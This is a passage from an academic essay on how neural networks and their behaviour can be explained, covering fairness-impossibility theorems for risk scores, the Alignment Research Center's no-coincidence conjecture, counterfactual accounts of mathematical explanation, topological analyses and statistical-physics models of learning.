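| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 400 | 160 |
| All people with a high-risk rating | 500 | 200 |
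| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The false-positive rate is four times as high in group A as in group B. A different precision and miss rate would change both false-positive rates but not their ratio, as long as the two groups have the same precision and miss rate and some of the high-risk ratings are wrong. The ratio comes from the odds of reoffending, which are 1 to 1 in group A and 1 to 4 in group B.

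In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, this difference would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The gap ProPublica found was larger, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that are meant as probabilities. They considered three conditions:

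1. Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 30%, for example, 30% reoffend.
2. Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. To see why, let x be the average score of people who don't reoffend and y the average score of people who do. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. For the two groups above, this gives

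500x + 500y = 500
800x + 200y = 200

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who reoffends scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a neural network, a questionnaire or a judge. A version of it also holds when scores only have to meet the conditions approximately.

Buijsman uses this theorem as an example of explanation by constraint, alongside the information bottleneck, a theory about why large networks generalize. But his first condition differs from the theorem's. It requires people in both groups to have the same chance of a positive prediction, which Kleinberg and colleagues call statistical parity and distinguish from calibration. If the base rates differ, a system that rates people by tossing a coin meets all three of Buijsman's conditions, while a perfect predictor fails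 the first. If the first condition is calibration instead, the perfect predictor meets it and the coin toss does not.

With the original conditions, the theorem fits Lange's account well. The algebra is more necessary than any causal law, and the base rates and fairness conditions are part of the question. Someone who thinks only causes explain can reply that the base rates make a difference, since equal base rates would remove the conflict. Lange would agree, as he does about the number of strawberries. But even a complete causal history of COMPAS would not show that its successor must have the same problem.

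The theorem's explanation is narrow, as in the case of the cicadas. It does not explain why the developers of COMPAS ended up with equal precision rather than equal error rates, or why the base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending as a future arrest, so the base rates depend on the police as well as on the defendants.

### Reasons and coincidences

A theorem about all possible scores does little to explain why one particular network performs well. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, wants to explain such facts with formal arguments about a network's weights. Necessity isn't much help here, because once the weights are fixed, every fact about the network's outputs, including any that is true by accident, is mathematically necessary.

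The Center needs another way to separate reasons from accidents. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for any digit to be special. If 11% of the digits were threes, they would expect to find an explanation.

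In 2025 Eric Neyman turned this into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn a string of 0s and 1s into another string of the same length, and never turn two different strings into the same one. Let the strings have 3n digits, and suppose that no string ending in n zeros produces another string ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ strings that end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambled its input at random, each of them would have a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ of producing another, so the probability that none does is roughly

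(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

The probability is about 1 in 5,000 for n = 3 and about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every digit turns zeros at the end into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short hint about its structure. For every circuit with the property, some hint makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no hint does. The Center compares a hint to a heuristic argument, which gives good evidence but is not a proof. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. NP = coNP implies that whenever a puzzle of a certain broad type has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, with one additional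 assumption, a weak version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

A trained network is a similar case, because its loss is far lower than that of a network with random weights. The Center infers that something in the trained network's structure must be responsible, though not necessarily anything a person could understand. Neyman writes that if the conjecture were false, the Center might lose faith that networks can be explained in this sense and change direction. He also suspects that nobody could ever prove the conjecture, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

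### Proofs that measure understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues studied very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that had learned to pick the largest number in a short list. They proved that such a network gets at least a certain share of lists right. Running the network on every list would always prove this, but there are about 16.8 million lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Knowing how the network works makes a shorter proof possible.

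The network that adds up its words shows why a shorter proof is a sign of understanding. Ten different words can be put in 3,628,800 orders, and someone who doesn't know how the network works can run it on all of them to find that the output never changes. Knowing that the network adds lets them prove this in one line, because order doesn't affect a sum.

A short proof may guarantee a lower accuracy than the network actually has. In the study by Gross and colleagues, how close the guarantee came to the true accuracy measured how faithfully the researchers' account described the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats these proofs as a way to grade causal-mechanistic explanations. It adds that a useful guarantee generally requires such an explanation, so on this reading the proof does not replace the explanation.

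Even on this simple task, the method was limited by the many small errors in a real network that follow no pattern. A proof has to assume that these errors all combine in the worst possible way, so its guarantee weakens as they accumulate. Gross and colleagues also report that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks. They suggest settling for heuristic estimates of what typically happens.

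### The program in 2026

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a new, more concrete goal, which is to understand a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. The Center hopes that the matching sampling principle is true. Under this principle, for any network design, some method of estimating the network's behavior from its weights does at least as well as random sampling, on average over networks with random weights.

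The counting network gives a small example of how this can work. Suppose each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sum x₁ + x₂ is then 1 on average, and so is h₁. The value of h₂ is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so the average output is 0.5. Tracking only averages gives an estimate of 1, because x₁ + x₂ − 1 is 0 on average and h₂ is therefore taken to be 0. Also tracking how much the sum varies, and treating it as a bell curve, gives 0.46. The Center's method for larger networks also passes such summaries from layer to layer, and more detailed summaries usually give better estimates.

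*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, claims that by 2026 this method was beating random sampling on multilayer perceptrons (plain layered networks) with random weights. It expresses much less confidence about trained networks, which are the ones people want to understand. The Center does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial case in which pointing out some structure in a network corrects a failed estimate. The Center also hopes to detect when a network gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but nobody has managed to state that hope as a precise conjecture.

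Even the central term, "mechanistic", is unsettled. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton presents the matching sampling principle as a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability, but according to the personal account, the Center has no clear definition of the term. The working rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior.

Some reasons may also be impossible to find by studying a finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that people can learn nothing useful from its code beyond its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, its structure would remain, but no practical analysis of the weights would uncover it. The Center therefore plans to watch networks during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. The search for mathematical reasons would then depend on the causal history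 of the weights.

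## The view that any dependence explains, and the problem of direction

Causal and mathematical explanations may explain in the same way. The philosopher James Woodward holds that a causal explanation lets people work out what would have happened if things had been different. For example, someone who can explain why the counting network outputs 0 for the input (1, 1) also knows what it would output if one input were off, or if someone switched off h₂. Woodward, Alexander Reutlinger, Lina Jansson and Juha Saatsi have extended this idea to non-causal explanations. In their view, explanations of both kinds show what the explanandum counterfactually depends on. One thing counterfactually depends on another if it would have been different had the other been different.

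The strawberry example fits this view easily, since the mother's failure depends on how many strawberries she has. Saatsi considers the explanation non-causal even if that number counts as a cause, because the link between the number and the failure is more necessary than any causal law.

### Whether necessity does the explaining

Saatsi agrees with Lange that the mother was bound to fail, but he doubts that this necessity explains her failure. For the particular number of strawberries she has, pure logic can prove that she must fail, without any arithmetic. Someone who knew only that proof would not know that one more strawberry would have let her succeed. Arithmetic shows how the result depends on the numbers, though it makes the failure no more necessary than the logical proof does. Saatsi thinks we understand the failure by seeing this dependence.

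He also points out that necessary results are easy to find. Suppose two objects have a mass of 1 kilogram each, and someone asking about their combined mass takes for granted that masses add. Then the combined mass is 2 kilograms because 1 + 1 = 2. This result is as necessary as the mother's failure, but the explanation is shallow at best.

Saatsi's objection to Lange's double pendulum example is less convincing. He describes forces that would give the pendulum at least 8 resting positions, or at least 12, and concludes that the explanation depends on the forces as well as on the doughnut shape of the pendulum's configuration space. But a pendulum with at least 8 resting positions also has at least 4, which is the fact Lange wanted to explain. Saatsi leaves open how many of Lange's other examples the dependence view can handle.

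### Supposing that a theorem is false

The number of strawberries could have been different, but the fact that 23 is not divisible by 3 could not. If the mother's failure depends on that fact too, it must make sense to ask what would have happened if 23 had been divisible by 3. This is difficult on David Lewis's account, which counts "if A had been true, B would have been true" as correct if B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. There is no possible world in which 23 is divisible by 3, so every statement about what would have happened in that case counts as correct, including both "she would have succeeded" and "she would have failed".

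Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley avoid this problem by considering impossible worlds as well as possible ones and asking which are most like ours. Mark Povich describes their method in *The Narrow Ontic Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation*. To suppose that 13 has the factors 2 and 6, they change multiplication so that 2 × 6 = 13 and keep as much of the rest of arithmetic as they can. They call this a "surgical strike". The change soon leads to contradictions, since 6 + 6 would presumably still be 12. They answer that everyday counterfactuals leave things unresolved too. People who ask what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown a rock do not go back to her birth to work out why she didn't.

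With this method, we can answer the question about 23, but the answer depends on how much of arithmetic we choose to keep unchanged. If 23 were divisible by 3 and little else were different, the mother could have succeeded.

Another problem is that far too many facts depend on mathematics in this way. Baron describes a train that leaves at 2:00, travels 10 kilometers at 10 kilometers per hour, and arrives at 3:00. If 10 divided by 10 had been 2, it would have arrived at 4:00. Yet its arrival time has an ordinary explanation in terms of speed and distance. So dependence on a mathematical fact can't be all that distinguishes the strawberry explanation from ordinary ones.

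### Running an explanation backwards

Craver and Povich (2017) raised a more serious problem in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*. They built a reversal of each of Lange's examples, an argument with the same mathematics and form that runs in the wrong direction. Their reversal of the strawberry example is below, along with a similar one for the network that adds up its words.

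| | Explanation | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | Mary has 23 strawberries and three children. 23 is not divisible by 3. So she cannot share them equally. | Mary shared her strawberries equally among her three children. 23 is not divisible by 3. So she did not have 23. |
| Network | This network only adds up its words. A sum does not depend on order. So it gives the same output for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". | This network gives different outputs for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". A sum does not depend on order. So it does not only add up its words. |

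All four arguments are sound if their premises are true, but the reversals only give a reason to believe their conclusions. An engineer who sees different outputs for the two sentences can be sure that the network keeps some record of word order. But the network keeps that record because someone designed it to, not because its outputs differ.

Craver and Povich set aside cases that involve people's intentions. Mary might bake 24 cookies because she plans to share them equally, and an engineer might record word positions because she wants the network to distinguish the two sentences. These are causal explanations, in which a plan comes before the result.

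Lange's ranking of necessity cannot exclude the reversals, because each explanation and its reversal use the same theorem. Craver and Povich conclude that the direction of explanation comes from facts about the world, such as that the children's portions come from the pile. They add that the dependence view has the same problem. In some contexts it is true that if a flagpole's shadow had been longer, the pole would have been taller, but the shadow's length does not explain the pole's height.

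### What the question takes for granted, again

Lange can reply that a reversal relies on a fact that is not part of the task or arrangement in question. The number of strawberries is part of the mother's task, whereas a successful division is not part of what makes a pile of strawberries the pile it is. Craver and Povich respond by rewording the question to ask why the strawberries that Mary shared equally among her three children did not number 23. The equal division is then part of the question. Lange could insist that the equal division only seems to be part of the arrangement, while the number 23 really is, but Craver and Povich do not see how to draw that distinction.

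What people have in mind when they ask a question is not enough to exclude the reversal. The reply seems better at first for networks, because a network's design, rather than its outputs, seems to make it the network it is. But people often identify a network by its job. A customer who asks why her translation system doesn't simply add up its words may take for granted that it can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

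In a related objection, Povich argues that Lange can exclude a reversal about a knotted shoelace only by denying that there are knots that by their very nature can be undone. That denial is an assumption about what exists, and it does not follow from the mathematics.

Povich's own account keeps Lange's narrow questions but looks for dependence. An explanation is distinctively mathematical, he proposes, if the explanandum depends only on a mathematical fact, and would do so in any world where the explanandum holds. Compare these two statements:

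1. If 23 had been divisible by 3, Mary's 23 strawberries would have been divisible equally among her three children.
2. If 23 had been divisible by 3, the strawberries that Mary shared equally among her three children would have numbered 23.

The first must be true. The second is usually false, because if Mary actually shared out 24 strawberries, a change to the number 23 would give her no reason to have fewer. It could be true in unusual cases, such as when Mary always picks 23 strawberries if she can share them. Povich therefore requires the dependence to hold in every such world. Something might also stop Mary before she starts sharing, so he applies the test to the fact that the strawberries are not equally divisible, and treats her failure as a consequence of that fact.

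The account has the awkward implication, which Povich accepts, that Euler's general theorem does not explain why nobody could complete the walk in Königsberg. If the theorem had been false for some other layout, the walk in Königsberg might still have been impossible, so only the narrower fact about Königsberg's layout explains the failure. By the same reasoning, the general fact that sums do not depend on order would not explain why the adding network gives the same output for the two sentences, and only a fact about those particular lists of numbers would. This is a serious drawback, because the general fact is what shows that every network of that design must fail.

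Povich also needs something to give the dependence its direction. One of his suggestions is that Königsberg's bridges are an instance of an abstract structure, and not the reverse. To block some reversals he must then deny that "the network that permits such a walk" names a single mathematical object. He admits that this, too, is an assumption about what exists. He prefers his account to Lange's mainly because it treats causal and mathematical explanations as two kinds of the same thing.

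### Whether dependence is vaguer in reverse

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, as well as Jansson and Saatsi, look for the direction in the dependence itself. In Buijsman's summary, they argue that backward statements, which go from the outcome to what explains it, are indeterminate. A mother with 23 strawberries can't divide them evenly among her three children, but her failure doesn't determine that she had 23, since she would also have failed with 22 or 25.

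Lange objects that the vagueness disappears once someone describes the outcome in enough detail. If the mother gave each of her three children 7 strawberries and had 2 left over, she must have started with 23. Buijsman adds the example of machine learning tools that calculate the smallest change to an input that would have led to a different output, such as the smallest change that would have led an algorithm to accept a rejected job application. Given a precise definition of "smallest", such a tool can return a single answer.

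Training can be just as definite in both directions. Take the network with one weight, which starts at w = 1 and has one training example, x = 2. If the right answer for that example is y, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 gives

new weight = 0.6 + 0.2y

For y = 6, the new weight is 1.8. Solving for y gives

y = 5 × new weight − 3

So if the new weight had been 2, the right answer would have been 7. Each number determines the other exactly, but the training example explains the weight and not the other way around. Buijsman notes that something similar is possible with real networks, because researchers can often work out what data a network was trained on, even without full access to it.

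Indeterminacy doesn't exclude Craver and Povich's original reversals either. If Mary divided her strawberries equally, it follows that she did not have 23, just as firmly as it follows from her having 23 that she cannot divide them equally.

### The order in which a program runs

Buijsman answers that a program has a built-in order. Even if the program is an abstract object, as he believes, any computer that runs it must carry out earlier steps before later ones, and later values cannot affect earlier ones. In the one-weight example, changing the right answer from 6 to 7 before the training step changes the new weight to 2. If a researcher instead overwrites the new weight with 2 after the step, the right answer is still 6.

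This works well for the relations between training data and weights and between inputs and outputs. It also deals with the reversal about the adding network, because the design is in place before the network produces any output. But Buijsman admits that it does not help with explanations by constraint, such as the theorem about fair risk scores. The theorem does not describe a procedure with a first and last step, and is not about any particular system.

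Reversing the theorem shows the difficulty. Suppose an imperfect risk score meets all three fairness conditions for two groups. Then the same share of people in each group must reoffend, but the score does not explain why they do. A rule that earlier facts explain later ones would give the wrong direction here, because the program rates defendants before anyone knows who will reoffend. Buijsman concludes that the direction of non-causal explanations probably comes from different sources in different cases, which is also Lange's view.

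Imagining interventions works better here. Replacing the score with one that breaks a fairness condition need not change how many people reoffend. But if the share of reoffenders rose in only one group, no imperfect score could meet all three conditions. This difference is a fact about scores and people that cannot be derived from the algebra, so it supports Craver and Povich's claim that the direction comes from the world. Defenders of the dependence view can accept that claim, but they then have to say which kinds of dependence explain. According to Povich, Reutlinger takes the more radical view that non-causal explanations don't need a direction. That would remove the main objection to explaining a network's design by its outputs.

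### Kostić's four conditions

Researchers who study the overall structure of networks need a standard for deciding when a structural feature explains anything. Daniel Kostić has proposed one for topological explanations, which rely on a pattern of connections or on features of shape such as the number of holes. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, applies it to deep learning. The fact that a is F explains why b is G, where a and b are often the same thing, if:

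1. a has the topological property F.
2. b has the empirical property G.
3. If a had had a different topological property instead of F, b would have had a different empirical property instead of G.
4. The fact that a is F answers the question of why b is G.

The first two conditions exclude the reversal of the Königsberg example, because a completed walk is not a topological property of the city. But they exclude it by definition, which doesn't settle why the layout should explain the walk.

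Rabiza mostly uses the third condition, which a correlation alone does not meet. The best evidence that the condition is met comes from interventions. A mathematical proof can also support this, as in Rabiza's example of a network with too few hidden units for its task. When neither is available, he considers simulations, results from several independent sources, and background knowledge about how such systems work.

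By this standard, some of the best-supported explanations concern networks that take a graph as input, such as a map of friendships. CF-GNNExplainer searches for the fewest connections whose removal would change the network's prediction, then checks the result by removing them and running the network again. A weaker case is a program that classifies a worm's neurons by comparing their connections with those of neurons whose labels are known. A different pattern of connections would lead to a different label, but only because the programmers wrote that rule. Rabiza regards many published accounts as "candidate explanations" that still need evidence of dependence.

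### A circle of filters

Networks that process images often slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. In *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) treated each 3-by-3 filter as a point in nine-dimensional space. In one experiment, they took 6,400 filters from the first layers of 100 networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and kept the 1,920 in the most crowded regions. These points lay roughly on a circle. Each filter on the circle detects an edge, and the angle of the edge changes with the filter's position around the circle.

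Rabiza describes the circle as appearing reliably in first-layer filters across datasets and stages of training. But in the original paper, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found no significant circle in the first layer of networks trained on grayscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, once training was well advanced. A circle had appeared there after 400 training steps and broken apart by 500. A circle began to appear in the second layer at 2,000 steps. Networks trained on the color photographs did have the circle in their first layer.

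The researchers also manipulated the first layer. As Rabiza describes it, they trained otherwise identical networks on MNIST with that layer fixed to an ideal circle of filters, fixed to random filters, or free to learn. They then tested the networks on photographs of house numbers, and those with the ideal circle did substantially better than the others. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) likewise reports that using known filter structures improved generalization.

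Rabiza counts this among the clearest evidence from manipulation in the field, although nobody tested what happens when a network loses a circle it has already learned. A full circle of filters also detects edges at every angle, which random filters do not, so the improvement may have come from the edge detectors rather than the shape they form. Rabiza recognizes that changing a topological property usually changes several other properties at once.

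### Predicting test results without a test

Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, tried to estimate how much worse a network would do on new data than on its training data. They ran the training examples through the network and measured how strongly the activity of each pair of units was correlated. They linked the most strongly correlated units first, then gradually relaxed the requirement. Loops of linked units appear during this process and later fill in. Two averages summarize them: λ, how long a loop lasts, and μ, the midpoint between its appearance and its disappearance. The estimate is

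estimated gap = c₁λ + c₂μ + c₃

The three constants come from a linear fit between these averages and the performance gap. The method therefore needs no test data for the network it is applied to, but someone must first measure the gap in other networks. Rabiza reports that the method's predictions of test accuracy were off by between 4.6% and 8.45%.

That is useful for prediction, just as a barometer is useful for predicting storms. But training produces both the loops and the gap, so one could accompany the other without affecting it. The sign of the relationship is also unclear. Rabiza writes that longer-lasting loops go with smaller gaps, whereas Corneanu and colleagues define all three constants as positive, which would make the estimated gap grow with λ. To show that the loops affect the gap, researchers would need to change them while keeping the rest of the network as similar as possible,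 and then measure the gap again.

### Ten thousand architectures

Stier and Granitzer's *Structural Analysis of Sparse Neural Networks* (2019) examined the pattern of connections itself. They generated 10,000 random graphs, turned each one into a network and trained it on MNIST. According to Rabiza, the graphs had 50 to 500 points and 97 to 4,365 connections. Variation in eccentricity was one of the properties most strongly associated with accuracy. A point's eccentricity is the number of connections on the shortest route to the point farthest from it. Architectures in which this number varied more from point to point tended to be more accurate.

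This evidence is correlational too, but Rabiza thinks a plausible mechanism supports it. Short paths help training signals reach every part of a network, while long paths allow more steps of processing, so a mixture may be better than either alone. The direction of dependence is clearer than for the loops, since the researchers generated each architecture before training it and its accuracy could not have influenced its shape. But random graphs differ in many ways at once, and the study also compared accuracy with the numbers of points and connections. Some of the apparent benefit of varied paths could come from size. A better test would compare architectures with equal numbers of points and connections but different variation in eccentricity.

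## The view that statistical physics explains what networks share

Looking for the structural feature that makes one network better than another is useful only if structure matters, and it often matters less than people expect. Researchers long debated whether transformers or convolutional networks, which slide filters across a picture, are better at recognizing images. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report that the two perform about equally well given the same computing power, amount of data and training methods. If we explained each network separately, the match would look like a coincidence, as it would with Lange's two double pendulums. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice think that explaining such a match means showing why the differences don't matter.

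### When details make no difference

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, examine models that explain how a system behaves while looking almost nothing like it. Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a simulation in which particles move between points on a hexagonal grid and collide according to simple rules. Water molecules do not move on a grid, but when physicists average the simulated motion over many grid points, they get the flow pattern of water in a pipe, fastest in the middle and slower toward the walls.

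Batterman and Rice think the lattice gas explains because physicists can show that the details it gets wrong make no difference to the flow. They call such a model a minimal model. On the usual view, a model instead explains because it is accurate about something important, such as the main causes of the behavior. When systems that differ in detail share one large-scale behavior, physicists call this universality.

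Physicists show this with renormalization. They replace each small cluster of particles with its average, rescale the result, and repeat. Every round removes some detail. If two systems reach the same final form, which further rounds leave unchanged, they behave alike on large scales and belong to the same universality class.

Adding random numbers works in a similar way. Suppose two independent numbers are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their sum divided by √2, which keeps the spread the same, is −1.41, 0 or 1.41, and 0 is twice as likely as either of the others. If the same step is repeated on the results, the probabilities are close to a bell curve after several more rounds, and another round leaves a bell curve unchanged. Numbers that are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, with the same average and spread, end up at the same curve. The final curve therefore depends on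 the original spread but not on the original shape. Numbers with extreme values so common that their spread is infinite are an exception and never reach the bell curve.

A unit in a wide, untrained network also adds up many random products, so its sum roughly follows a bell curve whether the programmer picked the weights by tossing a coin or uniformly from a range.

According to *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defense of Batterman and Rice, the features of fluids that survive renormalization are locality (particles affect only their neighbors), conservation and symmetry. Batterman and Rice want an explanation to show why the features are necessary for the flow pattern, why everything else is irrelevant, and why such different fluids share these features.

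### Lange's reply

Lange published three objections to Batterman and Rice in 2015. First, he argued that if the lattice gas explains the flow of water because both belong to the same universality class, then water should equally explain the lattice gas, and no scientist thinks that it does. Craver and Povich later raised a similar problem for Lange's own account. Second, he argued that the model and the water share the feature of belonging to a universality class, so Batterman and Rice still rely on the usual view. Third, he denied that an explanation has to answer all of their questions. Someone can explain how a fluid behaves by citing a symmetry without explaining why the fluid has that symmetry.

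*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain, which is why many different systems behave alike. The lattice gas is one of those systems, so it neither explains the water nor is explained by it. This answers the objection about direction, but it means that the mathematical argument explains the shared behavior and the minimal model is only an example of what the argument covers.

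The defense's other replies are weaker. One is that although membership in a universality class may be a shared feature, we can't learn from it how accurate a model has to be. Someone who favors the usual view can answer that we can learn this from locality, conservation and symmetry, and that renormalization is just how physicists discovered that these features matter. Another reply, to Lange's last point, is that without renormalization the match between the simulation and the water might be a lucky accident. That is a good reason not to trust the simulation, but it doesn't show that an explanation of the water's flow would be incomplete.

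Even so, Batterman and Rice set a useful standard for theories of neural networks. To explain a real network's behavior with a simple model, researchers must show that the model behaves the same way and argue that the differences between the two don't affect that behavior.

### A sudden jump to perfect answers

A perceptron is a network with a single unit, which outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and −1 otherwise. In a binary perceptron, every weight is either +1 or −1. To study how such a network learns, physicists imagine a teacher that labels random examples. The teacher is itself a binary perceptron, and its weights are hidden. The students are all the binary perceptrons that might match those labels. With N weights, there are 2ᴺ possible students, including one identical to the teacher.

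Around 1990, several groups of physicists calculated how often a student that fits all the examples would be wrong about new ones. This error rate falls gradually as the number of examples grows, then drops abruptly to zero at about 1.245 examples per weight. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains that exponentially many students fit the examples below that threshold, while only the teacher fits them above it.

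The jump comes from a contest between how many students there are at each level of error and how likely each of them is to survive. Let Ω(ε) be the number of students with error ε. A student survives only by getting every example right, so after P examples the expected number of survivors with that error is

Ω(ε) × (1 − ε)ᴾ

*Exploring the Function Space of Deep-Learning Machines* (2017) uses the same formula as an approximation for deep networks. For the perceptron, both parts are easy to calculate. If a student has k wrong weights out of N, its overlap with the teacher is R = 1 − 2k/N, and its error is arccos(R)/π, as given in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*. For 100 weights and normally distributed inputs, the approximate values are as follows.

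| Wrong weights | Error | Number of students | Expected survivors after 50 examples | After 100 examples | After 150 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 10²⁹ | 9 × 10¹³ | 0.08 | almost 0 |
| 25 | 33% | 2 × 10²³ | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 600,000 | 0.001 |
| 15 | 25% | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹¹ | 50,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 6% | 100 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

Students with half their weights wrong are by far the most numerous at the start, but their answers are no better than chance, so the examples soon eliminate them. After 100 examples, most of the survivors have between 15 and 25 wrong weights. The survivors do not keep getting closer to the teacher as more examples arrive, because very few students are close to the teacher and the examples eliminate most of those early on.

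This effect is stronger in larger networks. With 10,000 weights, a student with one wrong weight has an error of about 0.6%, so it would make about 64 mistakes on 10,000 examples and has almost no chance of surviving. In this calculation, the last large group of wrong students has about 15% of its weights wrong and an error of about 25%. When that group disappears, no wrong students remain closer to the teacher, so the error falls straight to zero.

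For large networks, the calculation gives a threshold of about 1.448 examples per weight. Lyuu and Rivin proved in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that the expected number of wrong survivors grows exponentially with network size below this threshold and vanishes above it. The figure is higher than 1.245 because a few unusual sets of examples can inflate the average. If one set in a million left a trillion wrong survivors and the others left none, the average would be a million.

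Physicists obtained the lower figure by working out what happens with a typical set. They used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that lacked a rigorous justification. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved that the method's predictions were correct for the perceptron and many similar problems, and put the threshold at about 1.249.

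Between 1.249 and 1.493 examples per weight, only one teacher fits the examples, but perhaps no practical method can find it. Barbier and colleagues studied approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly revises its estimate of every weight, and it finds the teacher only above about 1.493. They know of no efficient algorithm that does better and suspect that none exists.

### Whether deep networks jump too

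The jump depends on the weights taking discrete values. Barbier and colleagues also analyzed a perceptron in which some weights are zero and the others come from a bell curve, and its error falls smoothly. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) reported that when weights vary continuously and the training error changes smoothly with them, the error on new examples eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. The weights of ordinary deep networks vary almost continuously, so the binary perceptron is not a good model of how their error falls.

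*Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) nevertheless proposes that deep networks have similar transitions. It describes training with two numbers. The load is roughly the amount of good data relative to the network's capacity, and the temperature measures how much randomness remains when training stops. Giving some examples random labels lowers the load. If the load falls below a critical value, the network can still fit its training examples but does badly on new ones. Stopping training early raises the temperature, which can restore good performance on new examples.

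In support, the paper points to three simple networks in which the error also drops suddenly. One takes the majority output of several units, another multiplies its units' outputs together, and the third has a single unit whose output switches back and forth as its input rises. This suggests that the sudden drop doesn't depend on the perceptron's exact structure. But the paper offers no argument like renormalization to show that a real deep network belongs with these three, and it calls its own model very idealized. Its account fits the known effects of random labels and early stopping, but other accounts may fit them too.

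### Learning one pattern at a time

The perceptron calculation describes which solutions exist but not how a network reaches one. Deep linear networks, whose units do not replace negative sums with zero, are simple enough to show the whole course of training.

The smallest example has one input x, one middle unit and two weights, a and b, so its output is abx. Suppose the right output is sx, where s is the strength of the pattern to learn, and let u = ab be what the network has learned so far. If the average of x² is 1, the loss is half the square of s − u, on average. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

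da/dt = b(s − u)
db/dt = a(s − u)

Each weight's growth depends on the size of the other. If the two start out equal, they stay equal, so a² = b² = u. The rate of change of u is b · da/dt + a · db/dt, which comes to

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow at first because u is small, speeds up as u grows, and slows down again as u approaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve. If u starts at u₀, then

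u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) e^(−2st))

and the network is halfway there at

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s)

With u₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 reaches the halfway point at t = 3.45, and a pattern of strength 2 at t = 1.90. Doubling the strength cuts the time by slightly less than half because s also appears inside the logarithm, but the ratio of the two times approaches one half as u₀ gets smaller.

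| Time | Share learned, strength 1 | Share learned, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 3% |
| 2 | 5% | 60% |
| 3 | 29% | 99% |
| 4 | 75% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 96% | almost 100% |

A network with only one weight instead learns fastest at the start, because its weight changes at the rate s − u, and it reaches the halfway point at t = 0.69 whatever the strength of the pattern. The slow start and the earlier learning of strong patterns both come from having a second layer.

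A larger linear network learns many patterns, or modes, each of which links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. For example, a strong mode might distinguish animals from plants, and a weaker one might distinguish birds from fish. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights line up with the modes, the network learns each mode along its own S-shaped curve and learns the stronger modes first.

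Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones. This is encouraging, but a deep linear network is a drastic simplification. It can only compute a linear function, however many layers it has, so it could never do the counting network's task. The equations fully explain the order of learning in the linear network, but for ordinary networks they offer a plausible explanation, which still needs an argument that the missing adjustment makes little difference to the order.

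### Why loss falls as a power of the amount of data

Large networks have one of the clearest regularities in deep learning. As researchers add data, weights or computing power, the loss on new examples falls along a predictable curve called a scaling law. For data, the curve has the form

loss above its minimum ∝ D^(−α)

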